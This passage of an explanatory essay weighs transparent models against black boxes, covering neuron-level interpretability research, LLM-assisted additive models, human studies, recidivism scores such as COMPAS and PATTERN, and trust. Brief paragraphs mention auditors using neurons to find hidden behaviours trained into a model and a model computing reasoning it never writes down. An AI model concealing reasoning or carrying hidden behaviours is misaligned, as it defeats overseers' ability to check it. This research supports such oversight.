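2. A second unit gives a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.
3. At the end of the text, the model uses the first unit's signal to find the opening mark, skipping everything in between.
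4. It copies the second unit's value from there, which raises the score of the matching closing mark.

Across the tasks studied, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar loss. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance on its task, which is good evidence that the model uses that circuit. A more accurate account of the behaviour was always possible, but it required more connections.

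"Interpretable" here means that a person can trace how the model performs a narrow task, not that anyone has traced the whole model. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. They also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and GPT-3 had thousands of times as many weights. Larger sparse models offered a better balance between capability and interpretability, so the disadvantage may shrink.

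Later work examined single weights instead of circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, and that this isn't true of ordinary models.

Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the two. These bridges let a mixture of layers from both models still predict text well. If this works for large models, researchers could study a behaviour in the sparse model and test their findings in the ordinary one, and nobody would have to use the weaker model.

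### Reading an ordinary network after training

Other researchers study the black box directly, through mechanistic interpretability. They take measurements inside the network and test ideas about them by switching parts off, whereas post-hoc explanations only imitate a model's output. If this work succeeded completely, a model could be complex without being a black box, and nobody would have to give up any accuracy for transparency.

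Much of this research concerns neurons. A neuron in a language model computes a single number, multiplies a fixed pattern by it, and adds the result to a running total that later layers use. For years, many researchers thought neurons were the wrong unit to study because a single neuron often responded to unrelated things. One neuron in an image network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts.

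In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. He had helped produce some of the original examples. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in *MIT Technology Review*.

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job when a neuron's positive and negative outputs are counted separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and people don't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable. He attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

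The 90% figure also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well call these two jobs. He accepts that the number changes with how jobs are counted, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model responds to two unrelated topics, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the question of who wrote the Gospel of John, but adds the word "John" in both cases. In the cases the researchers sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

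The most detailed test comes from Goodfire itself. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through only some of its many blocks of neurons, known as experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' outputs raised the loss by only 2.9%. The researchers also had AI agents write short descriptions of individual neurons. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

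That test is fairly easy with random text, because a passage about Colorado stands out from unrelated ones. Tigges and colleagues also ran a harder test, using the description to predict how strongly a neuron would respond to each token. Replacing the neuron's strong outputs with these predictions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching it off. The descriptions therefore capture much, but not all, of what a neuron does.

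### From one neuron to a whole answer

Even if every neuron had a clear job, a reader would still need to know how many contribute to an answer. The group inneratom-ai (2026) measured this in 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. For each token, they kept the most active neurons, switched off the rest, and found how many a model needed to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%, the same amount as in Goodfire's test.

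| Model family | Smallest and largest model, in weights | Neurons per token, smallest | Neurons per token, largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million, 27 billion | 14,000 | 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion, 14 billion | 31,000 | 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion, 7 billion | 45,000 | 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion, 8 billion | 121,000 | 170,000 |

Larger models used more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the total grew 36-fold. A person who spent one second on each of the 286,000 neurons the largest model used would need about 79 hours for a single token, and about four and a half years without a break for a 500-token answer. That would cover only what each neuron did, not how the neurons affected one another.

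Explaining a narrow behavior takes far fewer neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. But Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

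The connections between parts of a network are also hard to interpret. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that two components can have a strong connection even though they are never active together. Someone reading the weights like a computer program would mistake that connection for part of the computation, when it is actually useless or even harmful. The study used a model with a single layer, which suggests how far the field is from reading the largest models this way.

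Several researchers quoted in *MIT Technology Review* thought Cammarata's essay had raised expectations too high. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's computation. Christopher Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said the work was interesting but didn't significantly change the overall picture. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% don't really conflict, because labelling most of a model's parts is much easier than explaining how the model works.

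Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain whole models. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team used to focus on breaking networks down into understandable parts and describing how they interact. It now gives more attention to work that could help with safety soon, such as finding out why a model misbehaved.

Partial understanding of a language model can be useful. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours that further training had put into a model. An auditor can find a problem this way without following the whole computation, but can't be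 sure that nothing else is wrong.

A model's written reasoning doesn't make it transparent, because the model can compute things it never writes down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

### Using a language model to build a small one

For some tasks, people can use a black box to build a transparent model and then discard the black box. Chandan Singh of Microsoft Research, Rich Caruana and colleagues did this in 2023 with Aug-imodels, a method for sorting texts into categories, such as positive and negative film reviews.

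An ordinary additive model for this task learns a weight for each word or short phrase from labelled reviews. If "overlong" never occurs in those reviews, the model has no idea what to do with it. The Microsoft team instead had a language model turn each phrase into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for phrases with similar meanings. They then trained a single set of weights, w, to score the embeddings:

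score of a review = sum over its phrases of (w · embedding of the phrase)

Because "overlong" and "too long" have similar embeddings, "overlong" gets a sensible score even if it never appeared in training. Each phrase's score is a single number that doesn't depend on the rest of the review, so the developers can calculate it once, store it in a table and no longer need the language model for that phrase. In an invented example, "tedious" scores −2.1, "overlong" scores −1.3 and the other words score 0. A review containing both totals −3.4, which the logistic function converts to a 3% chance that the review is positive.

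The Microsoft team also used a language model to help build decision trees. If a tree checks whether a review contains "boring", the language model generates related phrases, such as "dull" and "tedious", that can be added to the check. The finished tree needs only a list of phrases, which a person can read and correct.

Both kinds of model were more accurate than the same models built without a language model. The additive version outperformed GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, while using about 10,000 times fewer parameters. BERT, a black-box model smaller than GPT-J, was still more accurate when trained on the same tasks. A reader can check every number in the sum but can't see why the language model treats two phrases as similar. The table can be very long, and because the scores are fixed, the method can miss meanings that depend on words far apart.

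Later methods use the language model to generate questions about the whole text instead of scoring phrases. In 2023, Josh Magnus Ludan and colleagues introduced Text Bottleneck Models, in which a language model proposes a concept from examples, such as "quality of service", and scores every text on it. A weighted sum of the scores gives the prediction. The language model then uses the wrongly predicted texts to propose another concept, and the process repeats. On 12 datasets, these models were about as accurate as GPT-4 prompted with a few examples, but less accurate than GPT-3.5 further trained on each task.

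Unlike the Microsoft team's phrase tables, a Text Bottleneck Model still needs a language model to score each new text, just as the 2HELPS2B seizure score depends on a specialist's readings. A person can read the review and dispute a low score for "quality of service" without knowing how the language model arrived at it. That kind of checking works when the answer is one of a few categories and the concepts behind it fit on a page. Nobody has found a comparable list of concepts for writing a program or proving a theorem.

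## What happens when people use the models

An officer fills in a form, the model turns the answers into a score, and a judge considers the score along with the rest of the case. Two models with the same AUC on past records can therefore lead to different decisions. Supporters of transparent models expect them to have an advantage at this stage because people can check a calculation they can see. Experiments give this idea only limited support, and records from courts and prisons show that published scores go wrong too.

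### Catching a model's mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, nearly all with a model's help. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same apartments, and everyone with a model saw the same predictions. Some people also saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while others saw only the predicted price. The model used either these two facts or eight, making four versions in all. Because the predictions were identical, any difference between the groups with a model had to come from how the researchers presented it.

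In the first experiment, 998 people saw one of the four versions and 252 had no model. Those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing its output, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact black box. On ordinary apartments, the model alone was more accurate than the people using it, so departing from its predictions made their estimates worse.

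The researchers showed participants the model's worst mistakes last. The model priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high, because it adds $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the formula gave estimates closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't. The result was the same in a second experiment with 750 new people and prices cut to a tenth.

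Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd apartment. In a third experiment, 1,000 people gave their own estimates before they saw any model, and those shown the formula no longer did worse. In a fourth, with 800 people, some were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the formula again corrected the model less when they had no warning, but there was no significant difference among those who were warned. The harm therefore seems to depend on how a screen or form presents the model, which an agency can change.

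Transparency helped the researchers design the misleading apartments. They read the formula and noticed how heavily it weighted bathrooms, and they point out that this would have been harder with a black box. Seeing the formula therefore helped people who had time to study the model but hindered people who were applying it to one case after another. A judge with a few minutes per case is much like the participants, while an auditor or a defence lawyer is closer to the researchers.

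These experiments are good evidence about cause and effect, but only for one kind of model and one task. The participants were members of the public who earned between $1 and $2.50 regardless of how well they did, and their answers did not affect anyone's freedom. Those who saw the two-fact model could also see six facts that it ignored, so they may have thought it too crude to follow. Judges see many similar cases and might either learn a model's weaknesses or stop looking for them.

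### Whether people understand transparent models better

The two-fact formula was easy to predict partly because it was short. People who saw the eight-fact formula were worse at guessing their model's output than people who saw the two-fact formula or either black box. Anyone who can read a formula can work out its answer, but few people do the arithmetic for eight facts.

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, compared several kinds of model in two surveys of 168 people each. One group worked in education and looked at models that predict which students will fail. The other worked in property and looked at models that predict which houses are worth at least $645,000. Each person saw one black-box and one transparent model, in random order.

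All participants received a summary of which inputs mattered most overall. Those with a transparent model also saw its formula or tree diagram. Some of those with a black-box model also saw a chart from SHAP, a post-hoc method that estimates how much each input raised or lowered a prediction, while the others saw only the summary. Participants then predicted the model's output for one student or house and named the model's most important input.

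Bell and colleagues found no significant difference between transparent and black-box models on either task, and participants rated the transparent ones as more confusing. The tree diagram led many people to name the question at the top as the most important input, even when it wasn't.

This result doesn't prove that the two kinds of model are equally easy to understand. Each person answered only one question of each type per model, and some misread the question about the most important input. Predicting an output also requires only limited understanding. A teacher may correctly guess that a model will flag a student with many absences without knowing how the model works. A defendant who wants to dispute a score needs to know how it was calculated. Bell and colleagues left out criminal justice because they studied only areas where they considered it ethical to use such models.

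Being able to predict a model's output doesn't guarantee better decisions either. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), a preregistered study of explanations, treats this ability as a minimum requirement, since an explanation that doesn't help people predict the AI's output is unlikely to improve their decisions.

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment closer to courtroom conditions in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They asked 48 people without relevant expertise to grant or deny parole to invented candidates based on the Broward County records. The researchers assigned copies of each criminal history to Black and white men and women, so that neither race nor sex predicted who would reoffend. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with both a recommendation and a chart of the AI's possible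 ethnic bias.

Participants showed significantly less bias by sex and ethnicity with the charts than when they decided alone. But the charts improved fairness only marginally over recommendations without them, so much of the benefit may have come from the recommendations, which the researchers had balanced in advance. The researchers also produced the bias charts with a random number generator, so the experiment shows how people react to a warning about bias, but not whether an accurate explanation of a real model would help them.

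### One wrong answer on a long form

In practice, a score can be wrong before anyone reads it. The objection that Rudin raised to the long COMPAS questionnaire rests on a short calculation. If each of 130 answers has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that a form contains at least one is

1 − 0.99^130 ≈ 73%

The result depends on how many answers the score actually uses and on the error rate, which Rudin assumed rather than measured.

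| Answers that affect the score | Forms with a mistake, 1% error rate | Forms with a mistake, 0.1% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 73% | 12% |
| 26 (the most that the COMPAS violence score uses) | 23% | 3% |
| 9 (the Public Safety Assessment) | 9% | 1% |
| 3 (the Broward County point table) | 3% | 0.3% |

Short models have fewer places for a mistake, but each mistake can change the result more. In the three-question table for Broward County, one wrong answer can move a person's estimated risk from 26.9% to 50%. In a sum of 26 answers, a typical mistake would change the total much less and might leave the person in the same risk band. The calculation therefore shows how often forms contain mistakes, but not how often those mistakes change a decision.

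Secret models can also make errors hard to correct after someone finds them. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in upstate New York, had a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation when the parole board turned him down in 2016. Rebecca Wexler blames a high COMPAS score in *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail*, a 2017 opinion article in The New York Times. Rodríguez found an error in one of the inputs, but the company that makes COMPAS kept the weights secret, so he couldn't show how the error had affected his score or persuade anyone to fix it. With a published point table, he could have calculated the corrected score himself.

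Rodríguez returned to the board in 2017 with the same score and won parole, so it is hard to say how much the score had mattered the year before. New York's board has often denied parole for other reasons. *Toward a Fairer Parole Process* (Heller, Green and colleagues, 2021) found that in 90% of the interviews sampled, the board denied parole at least partly because of the person's original crime. The board also denied parole to people with low COMPAS scores. Rodríguez's case shows that secrecy can stop a prisoner from correcting an error, but a single case can't show how often this happens.

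### Sentencing with a secret score

In 2013, police found Eric Loomis driving a car that someone had used in a shooting. He pleaded guilty to eluding an officer, and a judge who had seen his high COMPAS scores sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis objected to the secrecy of the COMPAS formula, because he couldn't challenge its accuracy without seeing it. His case led to Wisconsin's written warnings.

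In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It reasoned that judges were free to discount the score and that Loomis could check the answers on his own report. The court also ruled that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017.

Rodríguez's experience shows the weakness in this reasoning. He checked his answers and found an error, but couldn't use it without knowing the weights. The judge's freedom to discount the score has a similar problem. Rudin and colleagues cite the legal scholar Brandon Garrett, who observed that the judge understood the secret calculation no better than the defence did. Wisconsin now requires that judges be warned, among other things, that the company has not disclosed how it weighs the factors.

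According to Rudin, COMPAS scores don't account for the seriousness of the current crime, so judges must consider it separately, and many may not know this. A judge who assumes the score already covers the crime's seriousness might give it too little weight. A point table would show that it was left out. Northpointe replied to Rudin and colleagues that every agency using its tools has full access to their variables and scoring logic, though this access doesn't extend to the person being scored.

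### Errors in a published score

Errors can still occur when a formula is published, as US federal prisons have found. The First Step Act, a 2018 law, required the Justice Department to create a tool for assessing prisoners' risk of reoffending. The tool, PATTERN, uses a point score to place each person at minimum, low, medium or high risk. Generally, only people at minimum or low risk can use credits from prison programmes to leave earlier.

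Consultants hired to review the tool found mistakes at every stage, which the National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) sets out:

- The developers had miscoded some of their data. They counted each day of work in the federal prison industries as a separate completed work programme, for example, and counted joining other programmes as completing them. With these and other mistakes corrected, 37 of the 60 item weights changed.
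- The published scoring sheets contained typing errors. One sheet for women gave 0, 1, 2 or 3 points for the time since a serious incident, when the correct values were 0, 2, 4 and 6. The Bureau of Prisons reassessed 1,745 people because of such errors.
- Staff made mistakes when they scored people by hand. More than 20% of prisoners had a different risk level on record from the one that a computer calculated from their files.

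The consultants estimated that correcting the weights would move about 10% of prisoners to a different risk level and change whether just over 4% could benefit from credits. WUNC's *Flaws plague a tool meant to help low-risk federal prisoners* (2022) puts the number of people in the wrong risk category at about 14,000.

The hand-scoring figure is useful because it was measured, whereas Rudin assumed her 1%. If wrongly scored items caused all the mismatches, staff must have got at least 1.3% of PATTERN's 15 items wrong on average, and probably more, since many mistakes would leave the risk level unchanged. So her assumption was reasonable, and a fairly short transparent score can still be wrong for one person in five. Errors were most common on complicated items, such as counts of incident reports. In August 2021 the Bureau stopped relying on hand scoring and had software calculate every score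 from its records.

Accuracy tests did not reveal the faulty weights. The version of PATTERN with those weights had AUCs of 0.77 to 0.79, and the corrected version had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.79. Reading the scoring sheet wouldn't have been enough either, because it shows how many points a work programme is worth but not that the developers had counted days as programmes. The consultants found the error because they had the developers' data and code, and because the First Step Act requires a public review of the tool every year. Outsiders could review a secret formula in the same way if a law gave them access to it.

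The 2021 review also found that PATTERN overestimated general reoffending among Black women by 6 to 7% relative to white women, and underestimated it among Native Americans by 12 to 15%. The Justice Department then adjusted the tool so that more Black and Hispanic prisoners would qualify for programmes that can lead to early release, but according to NCJA's *DOJ Tweaks Risk Assessment Tool to Help Minority Prisoners*, it could not resolve all the disparities. Problems with records also continue. In *Federal Prisons* (2026), the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, made six recommendations to the Bureau of Prisons, several of them about improving its data collection.

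Prisoners use the published formula to make calculations that Rodríguez could not make with COMPAS. One told the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia that he would have been at low risk without the two points for his history of violence. In *Delorenzo v. Nunley* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Virginia, a prisoner had worked out that even if he took every available programme, his best possible score before release would leave him at medium risk.

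A prisoner who can name the disputed points can still lose. In 2025 another U.S. District Court denied the petition of a man who argued that the Bureau had wrongly counted his conviction for illegal gun possession as a violent offence. These cases cover only people who went to court, so they don't show how often prisoners find errors or get them corrected without a lawsuit.

### What judges do with the scores

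Even an accurate risk score has no effect if the judge ignores it. The best-known example is Kentucky, which in 2011 made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions, with a presumption that people at low or moderate risk should not have to pay to be released. In a 2018 study of more than a million cases, the economist Megan Stevenson found that judges changed how they set bail but gradually returned to their old habits. The share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly, and missed court dates and crimes before trial also rose somewhat.

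Kentucky used point scores throughout, so secrecy can't explain why their effect faded. Because the law applied to the whole state at once, Stevenson had to compare decisions before and after it, and other changes in those years could account for part of what she found. But according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, her later study with Jennifer Doleac of sentencing in Virginia also found that risk scores lost influence over time.

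A randomized trial can separate the effect of a score from the effects of other changes. In the first such trial in real courts, researchers compared decisions made with and without the Public Safety Assessment in 1,891 cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time. But they did not differ significantly from judges without the score in how often they released people who reoffended or were strict with people who would not have reoffended. The trial compared a transparent score with no score, so it can't show whether judges would have made better or worse use of a black box.

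Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Angelova and colleagues of 62 judges, some of whom did better than the algorithm they overruled. Those judges seemed to make good use of facts the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct before trial. When judges in Virginia departed from the recommendation based on the score, they treated Black defendants more harshly.

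Rudin expects transparency to help here, because a judge who can see what a score includes can tell which facts to add. This is plausible, but none of these studies tested it. Testing it would take an experiment in which some judges see the points behind a score and others see only the total. Rudin and colleagues also suggest limiting how judges use additional facts, for instance by letting judges lower the estimated risk but not raise it.

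In Louisiana, by contrast, a risk score alone can make a prisoner ineligible for parole. In *An Algorithm Deemed This Nearly Blind 70-Year-Old Prisoner a “Moderate Risk”* (2025), Webster describes Calvin Alexander, who had learned a trade, enrolled in drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record as his parole hearing approached, but became ineligible because a computer rated him a moderate risk. An error in a binding score is much more serious because no judge or board can overrule it.

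### What the law requires

Idaho has one of the strictest transparency laws for these tools. Since July 2019, the makers and users of pretrial risk assessments there have had to let the public inspect the records used to build and test them. Defendants can see all the data and calculations behind their own scores, and nobody can invoke trade secrecy to keep that material out of a court case. Rodríguez needed this kind of access, but Idaho's law doesn't cover parole decisions.

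Idaho's law addresses secrecy but not complexity. A company could comply by publishing a model made of hundreds of boosted trees, along with its data, and a defendant would have every number but no practical way to follow the calculation. Wisconsin requires only the written warnings. The First Step Act's annual public reviews apply only to the federal prison system.

Since February 2, 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. A police tool that predicts reoffending partly from past convictions would therefore probably be legal, but the Act classes such tools as "high-risk".

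The EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the agencies using them can interpret the output and human oversight is possible. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them until December 2, 2027. The interpretability requirement is weaker than full transparency, because an agency may be able to interpret a score even if no one can follow the calculation. The Act applies only to machine-based systems that infer how to produce their outputs, so it may not cover a point table that an officer adds up on paper.

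## Does trustworthiness follow from success at the task?

Many researchers and public bodies hold that people must understand a model before they can trust it. Shen quotes statements to this effect from Google, an editorial in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* and NIST, the US standards agency, and disagrees with them. Doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, he notes, and heart patients gradually come to trust their pacemakers. He thinks people should judge a model by what it does, and his argument has three premises:

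1. Trusting an AI system always means trusting it to fulfil some contract, which states what the system should do and on which cases.
2. A system's trustworthiness is the likelihood that it will fulfil that contract.
3. On some contracts, a black-box model clearly succeeds better than a transparent one.

Shen concludes that the black box is more trustworthy on those contracts. He doesn't extend this to recidivism, where he accepts that transparent models are useful. But a court that adopted his premises would also have to prefer whichever recidivism model was more likely to succeed.

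The idea of a contract comes from *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), in which Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues borrow it from the philosophers Hawley and Tallant. The contract doesn't have to be a legal document, but they insist that people state it explicitly, because different people can trust the same model to do different things. For example, a loan officer trusts a credit score to identify borrowers who will default, while an applicant trusts it not to block a loan he or she deserves.

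In Shen's version, a contract consists of a set of cases, one or more measurements of the model's behaviour, and a rule for what counts as success. For a recidivism model, the cases might be everyone a county arrests next year, the measurement might be the AUC for new charges within two years, and success might mean an AUC of at least 0.70. He then defines trustworthiness as

P(S = 1 | B)

S is 1 if the model fulfils the contract and 0 if it doesn't. B is the available evidence about how the model behaves, such as test results or a proof that a certain input can never raise the score. P is a probability, and the vertical bar means "given". The probability is partly subjective because two people can read the same evidence differently.

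A model with better average results can still be less likely to fulfil a contract. Suppose a contract requires an AUC of at least 0.70 in a county where neither of two models has ever run. The best estimate of the AUC there is 0.73 for a black box and 0.72 for a point table, but the estimate for the black box is less certain, with a standard deviation of 0.04 instead of 0.01. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the black box has a 77% chance of meeting the requirement and the point table has a 98% chance.

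Shen's formula also makes trustworthiness depend on who is judging. The company that makes COMPAS has the model's formula and test data, while a defendant has neither, so they could reach different probabilities for the same model. Elsewhere, Shen writes that a finished model's trustworthiness is fixed and only people's trust in it varies. This is closer to the definition from Jacovi and colleagues, who call a model trustworthy if it can keep the contract. Their definition and Shen's formula lead to the same conclusion only when the evidence is good.

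### Running a model and reading it

Shen describes a "ladder" of access to a model:

| Level | What the person can do | What the person can find out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because they don't know the model exists | Nothing |
| 1 | Run the model in a limited way, or see examples | What goes in and what comes out |
| 2 | Run the model at will on any cases | How well it does on any task and dataset |
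| 3 | Run it at will and follow its calculation | What it has learned and how it decides |

He argues that level 2 is enough to evaluate trust. A contract concerns the model's behaviour, which anyone who can run the model on any cases they choose can measure without seeing inside it. He adds that on many real problems, people need to run the model even if they can see inside it. Programmers test complex software as well as reading its code, and regulators want trials of a drug as well as a theory of why it should work. This second claim matters little for a point table, because anyone who can read one can also run it.

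A county can run a recidivism model at any time, but to learn whether the scores are right, it has to wait a year or two to see who reoffends. Even then, it learns little about the people it kept in jail. Shen makes the general point that an evaluator can measure success directly when plenty of cases from the contract are available, but otherwise has to infer it from other evidence. A county that adopts a model from elsewhere has to start by relying on such evidence.

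The people a model scores usually have less access to it than the people who buy it. Loomis, the Wisconsin defendant, could see his own answers and his scores, which is level 1 access.

### Trusting a tool and trusting the people behind it

Philosophers often distinguish trust from reliance. People rely on a stool to hold their weight, but they don't feel betrayed if it breaks. Jacovi and colleagues speak of trust in AI because users tend to attribute intentions to it. Shen regards AI as a tool without intentions, so he drops goodwill and integrity, which matter in trust between people, and keeps ability and predictability.

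If ability and predictability are all that matter, likely success is a sensible measure of trustworthiness. This is compatible with the definition a group of health-care experts reached in *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, which describes trust in AI as giving a system discretion over a specific task. But a person can be sure how well a tool works and still not trust the people and institutions responsible for it. An interview study on diagnosing rare diseases, *I don’t think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, discusses "indirect trust", in which people trust an AI system because they trust its developers and regulators.

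Shen sets this problem aside. He distinguishes using an AI system from facing one that somebody else is using, and says his paper is mainly about the first. He calls the second situation common and especially important, and compares it to nuclear weapons. One country may be quite sure that another's weapons work and still not trust how the other country will use them.

Criminal justice nearly always involves the second situation. The agency chooses the model, a company may supply it, and the defendant bears the consequences. In Jacovi and colleagues' account, trust also involves accepting a risk, and a defendant never gets the chance to accept or refuse it. The first premise is therefore reasonable for an agency deciding which tool to buy, but it covers only part of what a defendant has to worry about.

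### Contracts that ask for more than accuracy

Jacovi and colleagues allow a contract to cover almost anything useful. They suggest drawing contracts from the European Commission's guidelines on trustworthy AI, which include transparency, the ability to audit a system, and redress for people it harms. If a contract requires any of these, a high AUC can't show that a model fulfils it.

Shen's definition is narrower because he measures success only by running the model and examining its output. If a point table and a neural network gave the same score to every possible defendant, every measurement of their output would be identical, so on Shen's definition they would be equally trustworthy under every contract. Yet a defendant could check the point table's arithmetic on paper, but not the network's.

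Shen's claim that level 2 access is enough therefore depends on how he defines a contract. He says that the result follows from his definitions. A broader definition would be compatible with his approach, because he also lets contracts limit a model's running time and memory. Running time and memory use are properties of the program rather than of its answers, and so is the number of items that a person would have to add up.

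But if a contract can demand anything, supporters of transparent models can win every comparison by writing transparency into it. A demand for transparency needs a purpose that people can examine. In court, transparency could help a defendant correct a mistake or dispute the weight given to an old arrest. It's hard to think of a similar purpose for software that sorts holiday photographs.

Even a contract that covers only accuracy needs to specify the task. The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective correctly predicted who dies under normal hospital care, but it was dangerously wrong about who could safely go home. Its AUC measured success at predicting those deaths, and a hospital that hadn't specified the task could easily have taken it as evidence that the model was safe to use for deciding whom to send home.

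### When a high score comes from the wrong cues

The third premise requires a black box to succeed "clearly", and a good test result doesn't always establish that. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They tested the networks on new X-rays from both systems and from a third in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% at the other two.

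| Ranking method and test X-rays | AUC |
|---|---|
| Network, Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Network, Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| Network, NIH only | 0.733 |
| Network, Indiana | 0.815 |
| Hospital's pneumonia rate alone, Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.861 |

The last row comes from a rule that uses no information about the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai patient a higher risk than every NIH patient. This puts most pairs in the right order, because most of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and most of the other X-rays came from NIH. Neural networks can also use the hospital to predict pneumonia. A network trained to identify where an X-ray came from was right for more than 99.9% of those from the two hospitals.

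The score of 0.931 was therefore a poor measure of how well the network could recognise pneumonia. The network did much worse within each hospital, and its result in Indiana was close to its result at Mount Sinai alone. The Indiana figure is uncertain, since only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia, but even the top of its margin of error, 0.885, is below 0.931. When Zech and colleagues artificially made one hospital's pneumonia rate ten times the other's, the network scored better on new X-rays from those two hospitals but not on X-rays from Indiana.

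An extreme version of the problem arose early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Several groups trained networks to detect COVID using X-rays of COVID patients from one source and X-rays of other patients from another, so the networks could learn to tell the sources apart instead of recognizing the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built similar networks and found that their predictive performance fell by half on X-rays from sources not used in training.

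DeGrave and colleagues then used post-hoc explanation methods to see which parts of the image mattered. These often highlighted the small markers that show the left or right side of the body, which looked different in the two sources. To check this, they swapped the markers between an X-ray of a patient with COVID and one of a patient without it. The network's odds of COVID rose about a millionfold for the patient without COVID and fell by a factor of about 280 for the patient with it. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

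Removing the known cues may not solve the problem. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that after researchers removed several of them, including by cropping the images to the lungs, the networks still used signs of where the X-rays came from.

These cases partly support Shen. Zech and colleagues exposed the false success mainly by running the network on each hospital's X-rays separately, and the marker swap also requires only the ability to run the model. Shen recommends pessimism about untested abilities because models so often learn shortcuts. But the cases count against him too, because somebody has to think of the right test, and in the COVID study explanation methods helped suggest it.

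Testing at a new hospital can also miss a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex at both old and new hospitals. If men and women had COVID at different rates in both places, a network could use sex to raise its score without detecting any sign of disease. That would be a success if the contract required only accurate forecasts, but a failure if a doctor, who already knows the patient's sex, wanted independent evidence from the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that hospitals should require explainable AI before using such models.

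Their evidence doesn't show that a transparent model would have been safer. A much simpler model, a logistic regression on features taken from a neural network, had the same trouble with new hospitals. Transparent and black-box models also both performed worse when Wang and colleagues moved them between Kentucky and Broward County, where the data differed. That drop was several times the gap between the two kinds of model, so a lead of less than a point on one county's records doesn't show that a black box is "clearly" better in another.

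### Where Shen accepts that reading a model helps

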